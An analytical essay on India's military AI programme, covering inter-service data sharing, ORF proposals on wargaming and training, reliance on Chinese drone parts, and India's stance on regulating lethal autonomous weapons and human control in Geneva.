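Manoj Joshi blamed India's slow adoption of AI on procurement bureaucracy, rivalry between the services and a culture that avoids risk. He drew on the technology adviser Subimal Bhattacharji, who saw a tension between the government's ambition and "institutional inertia". Joshi himself added that if the Army, Navy and Air Force don't pool their sensor data, an AI model cannot check one service's information against another's, and no commander gets the whole picture.

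He inferred the lack of integration partly from the AI summit, where the Air Force and Navy were hardly visible. This is weak evidence, because a service can stay away from an exhibition for many reasons. He himself noted that the Air Force has programs that identify enemy aircraft and predict their actions, and has ordered 200 AI-powered drones for swarm attacks. According to NDTV's *AI Already Reshaping India's Wars* (2026), Rana said at the summit that all three services were already building AI into their operations, though they could each do this without sharing any data.

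The structure of the armed forces is better evidence for his point. India has seventeen single-service commands, none of which share a headquarters. The government created the post of chief of defence staff in 2019 and gave the first appointee three years to merge the commands into theatre commands, each controlling all the forces in one region. The Air Force objected that this would split up its aircraft and make it harder to concentrate them where they were needed. In August 2025 its chief suggested a single national headquarters for joint planning instead, but the other services opposed that. Tarapore thinks only firm direction from the Prime Minister's Office could end the deadlock.

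The Air Force's objection has some merit, since India has too few fighter squadrons to divide among theatre commands. But the services can share data before those commands are set up. Pant and Ankit K recommend common standards for data and interfaces, and they note that Akashteer, the Army's AI-enabled air-defence network, is already being connected to the Air Force's command system. Such connections seem worth the effort, since Pakistan's datalinks reportedly helped its weaker air force shoot down Indian jets in May 2025.

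### Wargames and training

Two ORF papers propose ways for the services to learn to fight together before a war. In a wargame, officers play out a conflict against a "red team" that acts as the enemy. In *The Case for Tech-Based Wargaming in the Indian Armed Forces*, Rawat (2024) argued that AI could generate more varied scenarios, make the red team more realistic and record the results for later study. India still relied mostly on traditional games, although the Navy had adopted software for some in 2019. The Army was planning a simulation centre with Tech Mahindra, but Rawat noted that it was still at the concept stage and would mainly train soldiers for small operations.

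Rawat found that AI was largely missing from the doctrines of all three services, which left them unsure what to ask developers to build. He wanted wargames to test how future theatre commands would divide up forces. Such wargames would be a practical way to approach Yogesh Joshi's question of who gets which drones.

AI wargames need a large store of military data, which Rawat said India lacked, and he found that the armed forces, intelligence agencies and civil service kept information from one another. The games are meant to break down these barriers, but they would need some of them removed first. Rawat is also more confident in the technology than his evidence supports. He called AI-based wargaming the "best feedback loop" for identifying uncertainties, but he writes in his table of American research projects that it is unclear whether one highly quantified approach would work for strategic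 games with a lot of uncertainty.

Banerjee (2025), in *The Case for Civil-Military Fusion to Enhance India's Military Training Ecosystem*, applied the idea of fusion to training the people who would use these systems. China's fusion policy is mainly about developing technology. Serving officers do most of the teaching in Indian military schools, and only officers serve in the organisations that play the enemy in exercises. Banerjee proposes adding regional specialists to write the scenarios and engineers to design the software. The paper contrasts India with the PLA, which has used AI-built scenarios in its wargames since 2017. At a Chinese wargaming contest that year, an AI system beat all the human teams. This suggests that software can make a demanding opponent for training, though a win in a game is poor evidence of what an army would do in a war.

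Banerjee also proposed a secure online training system for all three services, which now run separate ones. Military officers and civil servants first train together in large numbers at the National Defence College, after more than 25 years of service. Banerjee would start joint training much earlier. He also identified regular changes of posting as a barrier to technical expertise, and recommended scholarships for students who would then spend at least ten years in specialist civilian posts, exempt from rotation. This may be the most useful of the proposals, since officers who move every few years have little chance to learn how a complicated AI system fails.

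### Chinese parts in Indian drones

India's drone programme also depends on China, the country it is meant to deter. The Drone Federation of India, an industry body, counted 689 government tenders since 2021 that specified Chinese drones or components, 580 of them from Army units, according to Outlook India's *Chinese Drones In India* (2026). Business Standard's *Indian Army buying Chinese-made drone components, says DFI president* (2026) reports that the number rose from 190 in 2025 to 355 in 2026 up to 19 November. These two years account for almost four-fifths of the total.

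The federation's president, Smit Shah, said Army units were "asking for Chinese components by name". He also said the orders were small and that units used the parts mostly for training and assembly. A tender is an invitation to sell, so the count does not show how much the Army bought. The federation also has a commercial interest, since it wants a blanket ban on Chinese equipment, which would favour Indian suppliers. The Army had not responded when Business Standard published its report.

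The government banned Chinese parts in military drones in 2023, but they kept turning up. In February 2025 the Army cancelled an order for 400 logistics drones because they contained Chinese parts. Shah said a government laboratory now checks drones from private firms and rejects any with Chinese parts. If so, the Army is using small tenders to ask for components that it would refuse in a finished drone.

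Shah fears that Chinese parts could make drones vulnerable, though he called the concern precautionary and Business Standard reports no case of sabotage. Supply is the more certain problem. The federation estimates that India imports 80 to 90 per cent of the flight controllers that keep its drones stable, 90 to 95 per cent of their satellite-navigation modules and 70 to 80 per cent of their brushless motors. Most of these parts come from China, which could stop selling them in a crisis. India could stockpile parts for a few large surveillance aircraft, but this would be much harder for the loitering munitions and swarms that Yogesh Joshi recommended, because an army uses up hundreds of them.

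A stricter ban would leave India short of drones unless its own firms could make the parts. Those firms would need steady demand to justify building factories, but experts quoted in CNA's *'Nobody is going to help us'* (2026) warn that military orders are too unpredictable.

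## Autonomous weapons and human control: ORF authors on rules since 2016

The loitering munitions and swarms that Yogesh Joshi recommended also raise legal questions about how much a weapon may do without human approval and who is responsible when it hits the wrong target. Two ORF authors, Bedavyasa Mohanty and Trisha Ray, wrote about these questions at length. Both wanted rules on how armies use autonomous weapons, but neither wanted India to stop developing them. The government's position is much the same.

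### Mohanty's case for regulating use

The Observer Research Foundation published Mohanty's issue brief *Command and Ctrl* in May 2016, when governments were still holding informal talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Mohanty thought that banning the weapons outright would be difficult and "may be ill advised", given the military advantages of automation. He also opposed limits on developing them, because much of the underlying software has civilian uses that such limits would also restrict, and because he expected the technology to advance faster than governments could write rules for it.

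The argument that governments are too slow to regulate the development of autonomous weapons probably applies to regulating their use as well. Mohanty wanted governments to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", roughly the requirement that a person has a real say in an attack, and that kind of negotiation takes years.

Mohanty was more persuasive in arguing that rules should depend on what a weapon attacks. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1978, finds and shoots down incoming missiles by itself. Germany's Mantis guns do the same to projectiles fired at a base. Both weapons choose their own targets, but those targets are objects, and he saw little need for international rules about them. A treaty banning every weapon that can pick its own target would take away defences that sailors have relied on for decades.

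Mohanty then examined whether autonomous weapons could comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. He found nothing in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions that outlawed them as such, provided their programming kept them within careful limits. Using them lawfully was harder, because an army must tell civilians from combatants and call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military, which is difficult once a machine has released its weapon. He expected serious legal problems in cities but few at sea or in the air, where he thought civilians were so rare that use could be "unrestrained". That is doubtful, since fishing boats and airliners carry civilians there.

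Mohanty's only point about accountability for unlawful attacks was that human control would help to keep states responsible. He did not say whether the blame should fall on the commander who launched the weapon, the officer who approved it for service or the company that wrote its software.

His worry about India falling behind was at least as much about Pakistan as about China. India had the stronger conventional forces, and he feared that Pakistan would get autonomous weapons from China to cancel that advantage. He therefore wanted India to build its own with the help of private companies, and to press for an international regime that permitted the transfer of key technologies. He saw the United States as the natural supplier. He did not address the problem that rules loose enough to let the United States sell this technology to India would probably also let China sell it to Pakistan.

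### Ray on who answers for a machine

In *Beyond the 'Lethal' in Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Ray (2018) asked what these weapons could do for "middle powers" such as India, South Korea and Indonesia. She started from the principle, stated in that year's report by a UN expert group, that human accountability cannot pass to machines. Under humanitarian law, states and, to some extent, individuals can be held responsible, but machines cannot.

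She noted that India had not signed any of the additional protocols to the Geneva Conventions. The articles Mohanty quoted therefore do not bind India as treaty law, although customary law also requires distinguishing civilians from combatants. Ray argued that India could adopt its own rules on accountability without waiting to join them.

Ray thought surveillance was the easiest place to begin on India's land borders, partly because the Border Security Force was under strain, having lost 529 people to suicide and 491 in action. She dates these figures to 2012–2018 in this paper and to 2001–2016 in a later article, so the yearly toll is unclear. Surveillance systems don't have to be armed, though, and arming them makes accountability much harder.

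Ray distinguished armed systems with a human *in* the loop, which find a target but leave a person to decide whether to fire, from those with a human *on* the loop, which fire unless a person stops them. South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun, on the border with North Korea, had one mode that required an operator's permission and another that did not. After criticism, South Korea made the operator's decision a permanent requirement. Ray saw a use for weapons with a human on the loop as a first line of defence against a border incursion, because they respond faster and increase an attacker's immediate losses, but she acknowledged that they were "fraught with ethical issues".

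Ray wanted different degrees of human control in different places. At sea, she wanted a person with the necessary authority to decide whether to use lethal force, since a machine cannot weigh the diplomatic consequences of sinking a ship. In a crowded city, she considered accountability even more essential, but thought that operators might have too many decisions to make when seconds mattered. She suggested that skilled operators could supervise the system there instead of deciding each time.

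This would give people the least control where civilians are in the most danger. It also may not solve the problem, because an operator who cannot keep up with requests for permission probably cannot veto mistakes in time. But Ray was cautious about the idea, and wrote that machine learning was not yet reliable enough for a fully autonomous system in a city and that rushing one into service could do more harm than good.

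She proposed that the Army, Navy and Air Force each set up a "Futures Command" for long-term purchases, modelled on one the US Army had created that year. Each command would have a committee on human accountability to write guidelines on matters such as when a naval patrol could use lethal force outside a conflict. Every AI system the military bought would also need a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system can fail and try to limit them. For a weapon, the list would include cyberattacks and images designed to fool its cameras.

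This is probably the most useful idea about rules in the ORF papers, because India could adopt it without a treaty or trust in China. But three separate commands would not have reduced the rivalry between the services, which Manoj Joshi later blamed for slow adoption.

The new commands were also meant to fix procurement. A retired commodore, Sujeet Samaddar, told Ray that the services specified what should go into a weapon rather than what it had to achieve. They also bought in small batches to meet immediate needs, which gave Indian manufacturers too little work to build up production. Ray's example was the Navy, which had tried to buy new minesweepers three times in a decade while its old ones deteriorated. The paper says in one passage that two of the old ones still worked and in another that none did.

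Ray limited her conclusions to democracies with some transparency, because an unaccountable government has less reason to avoid killing civilians.

### India's position in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A Group of Governmental Experts took over the talks in 2017. Bharadwaj and Bhatt (2024) write in *India's Normative Stance on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that India chaired the group in 2017 and 2018 and still prefers it to other forums.

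India can give that support, and take a full part in the talks, with almost no risk of being bound against its will. In an undated interview with Analytics India Magazine, *In Conversation With Trisha Ray*, Ray explained that the convention works by consensus, so any party can block a new protocol. A state can also belong to the convention without accepting every protocol.

In *Playing the long game on autonomous weapons*, published in the Indian magazine *Seminar* in 2020, Ray called India's stance "ambivalent by design". She sorted governments into those that wanted a complete ban, those that thought existing law was enough, and those that would allow development under regulation, and placed India in the third group. She identified three defining characteristics of India's position, driven respectively by the need to provide for national security, to balance regulation against growth from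 AI, and to meet the obligations of a democratically accountable government.

Later in the article she lists only two characteristics, light-touch regulation and an awareness of inequality between countries, and explains them by security and the needs of India's young AI industry. She leaves out accountability, though she returns to it near the end. The omission matters because accountability does not fit easily with the other two. Taking it seriously would mean accepting some restrictions, while security and growth are both reasons for India to accept as few as possible.

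Ray's evidence that accountability shapes policy is rather weak. She quotes a 2014 Indian statement that rules should not encourage the use of force "just because it affords the prospects of lesser casualties to one side". But in the 2019 Ipsos poll she cites, 50 per cent of Indian respondents supported fully autonomous weapons, the highest share in any country surveyed, and 37 per cent opposed them. Opposition had risen by six points in two years, but that is still little pressure on a government. She also mentions that the authorities had used facial recognition to identify protesters and shut down the internet more than 350 times between 2014 and 2019. These are good reasons to want accountability, but they do not suggest that the government feels bound by it.

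India can hold all three commitments at once because of how it defines the weapons. In March 2019 its delegation listed five characteristics of an autonomous weapon:

- It works independently after launch until the final phase of an attack.
- It navigates, tracks targets and adapts to its surroundings.
- It tells friendly forces from hostile ones.
- It makes decisions that go beyond pre-programmed responses.
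- It learns, so that it can deal with situations it has not met before.

If a weapon must have all five, India's Harpy loitering munition does not count as autonomous, because it follows a fixed rule about which radar signals to attack. Ray found this definition close to Britain's, under which British officials said that no existing weapon was autonomous. The three features are therefore consistent, but only formally. India can promise that people will always be accountable for autonomous weapons and still buy Harpys, because almost no existing weapon meets the definition.

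The argument from inequality is weaker. India says that rules must not widen the technological gap between countries. Pakistan had a similar concern, that autonomous weapons would do most harm to developing countries without access to them, but it came to the opposite conclusion and in 2013 became the first country to call for a ban. A ban that everyone obeyed would help India against China, because it would remove a Chinese lead. India's preference for light rules makes sense only if it expects China to cheat or expects to catch up.

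China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them, which suggests it will keep its options open. Ray quotes the China analyst Elsa Kania, who judged that this diplomacy was unlikely to stop Beijing from building such weapons.

### The statements and policies of 2024 to 2026

India's position has barely changed. On 15 June 2026 its ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, told a UN meeting in Geneva that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", NDTV reported. He also asked for "equitable access" to AI for developing countries and warned against stigmatising the technology. Ray had found both of these themes in India's statements years earlier.

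The number of forums discussing the rules had grown. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI, which affirmed that international law applies at every stage of a system's life. India was one of 30 countries that sent views for the Secretary-General's report that followed. According to Singh, they all agreed that humanitarian law applies but remained divided over which forum should set the rules. He warned that parallel efforts could produce competing sets of rules.

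That is a reasonable concern, but it also favours the forum where India has a veto. The other efforts exist because of frustration with the slow pace there. Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) reports that the UN Secretary-General and the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a binding treaty by 2026. Lieutenant General Vipul Singhal was more patient in February 2026, when the UN talks had been going on for twelve years, saying that "consensus is complex, but it will come", according to Rediff's *AI in Defence*.

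India has moved faster at home. On the day of Singh's speech, it held an event in Geneva to present its framework for "trustworthy AI in defence", evidently the armed forces' Evaluating Trustworthy AI (ETAI) framework of October 2024. NDTV lists its principles as reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. These are sensible things to test, and close in spirit to the failure analysis that Ray had proposed. But human control is not one of the five, so a drone could be reliable, safe for its own side and well documented, and still attack without anyone's permission.

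The more important document is the AI policy for all three services, written by the headquarters of the Integrated Defence Staff. In March, Pubby (2026) reported in the *Economic Times* article *Killer robots, drone swarms, cyberwarfare* that the policy formally embraces lethal autonomous weapons, drone swarms, AI-powered cyber operations and predictive battlefield analysis. The services are to retain "meaningful human oversight". Mohanty had asked for meaningful human *control*. The difference may matter because a person who watches a swarm and can recall it exercises oversight, even if nobody approves each strike. Manoj Joshi's phrase from February, "keeping humans ultimately in command", would also allow this.

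The policy makes India's narrow 2019 definition harder for its diplomats to defend. If autonomous weapons are only future machines that learn, it is unclear what the services are embracing. If the policy also covers weapons like the Harpy, India is using a broader definition at home than the one it offered in Geneva.

Much of the policy also falls outside any treaty on autonomous weapons. A rule about machines that attack on their own would not cover software that picks out a target and recommends it to an officer, because a person still makes the decision, at least formally. Lieutenant General Karanbir Singh Brar's ORF essay of 18 November 2025 distinguishes "AI in Warfare" from "Warfare in an AI World" in its title, and a weapons treaty would cover only a small part of either.

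### Escalation at machine speed

The best reason to set limits early is the risk of an unintended war. If India and China both stationed armed autonomous drones near the LAC, a routine patrol by one army could set off the other's drones, their fire could trigger a response, and the fighting could spread before either commander knew how it began. Pooja Arora's *New arms race* in The Sunday Guardian warns that a swarm could strike in fractions of a second, too fast for any commander to respond. The Carnegie paper uses the term "flash wars". In September 2026 the Indian expert Sujan Chinoy told a defence forum in Beijing that AI was reducing the time available for decisions and that global norms were urgently needed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Expert Urges Global Norms for Military AI Ahead of Battlefield Deployment* (2026).

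Human control does not guarantee restraint. People escalated Operation Sindoor before they ended it. If autonomous weapons fired back at each other, people would have less time to stop the fighting, though this danger is still hypothetical.

Nuclear weapons make this much more serious. Pakistan has short-range nuclear weapons intended to stop a rapid Indian invasion. In her 2018 paper, Ray suggested that a network of autonomous sensors and armed units could "potentially eliminate" them before Pakistan used them, and she presented this as an advantage. If Pakistan's generals believed that, they would have a strong reason to disperse the weapons in a crisis, or to fire them before they lost them. Ray called autonomous systems a plausible tool for calming border conflicts, but using them this way would make those conflicts more dangerous.

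The usual reply is that rules would not bind India's rivals. Even if China signed a treaty, India could not easily check that it was complying. South Korea's sentry gun, for example, could fire with or without human permission, so an inspector who examined it from the outside would learn very little. Regulating use, as Mohanty prefers, would make compliance even harder to check, since the first proof that an enemy had broken the rule might be an attack. Pakistan supports a ban, but Ray thought that support was unlikely to last if India deployed autonomous weapons, which is a reason for India to be cautious about deploying them first.

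This reply works against a general ban, but not against limits that India would want to keep whatever its rivals did. Takshashila Institution's *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (2025) considers an outright ban unlikely, but proposes that no country make autonomous weapons part of its nuclear force. India would lose nothing by following that rule alone, because an accidental nuclear launch would be a disaster for India whether or not China had made the same promise. The same reasoning applies to leaving Pakistan's nuclear weapons off the target list of any autonomous system, though India would have to convince Pakistan that it had done so.

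Rivals can also reduce the danger without a treaty. A paper from the United Service Institution of India recommends confidence-building measures, which the United States and the Soviet Union used in the Cold War, as the most practical course while no enforceable rules exist. India and China could, for example, tell each other which stretches of the LAC they patrol with armed drones. This would be easier to check than a promise about software, since each side could see where the other's drones were flying.

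### Whether limits would keep India behind China

Rules have not held India back so far. No treaty on autonomous weapons has restricted it in the ten years since Mohanty's brief, and a looser rule in Geneva would not fix the procurement and data problems that Manoj Joshi blamed.

A future requirement for human approval could still put India at a disadvantage, and Mohanty's brief helps to judge how large it would be. Militaries divide an attack into finding a target, fixing its position, tracking it, choosing a weapon, engaging and assessing the damage. Mohanty cited the argument that engaging takes the least time of these steps, so replacing the person there with a machine would save very little. India could automate the search and the tracking, which take most of the time, and leave the decision to fire with an officer. The argument fails when the whole sequence lasts only seconds, as it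 does for a ship under missile attack, which is a reason to treat weapons like the Phalanx separately.

Keeping an officer in charge also requires a working link to the weapon. Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan's chapter in the ORF volume *The Future of War in South Asia* (Joshi and Das, 2021) discusses anti-satellite weapons as a growing response to the PLA's capabilities in space. The chapter is not about AI, but it matters for human control because a drone beyond the horizon often depends on satellites to reach its operator. If China opened a border war by jamming satellite signals, as Bommakanti thought it might, drones that needed permission to fire could stop being useful when the Army most wanted them, and commanders would be under pressure to let them attack without it. A policy of human oversight has to specify before the war whether a drone that loses its link should return to base or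 carry on.
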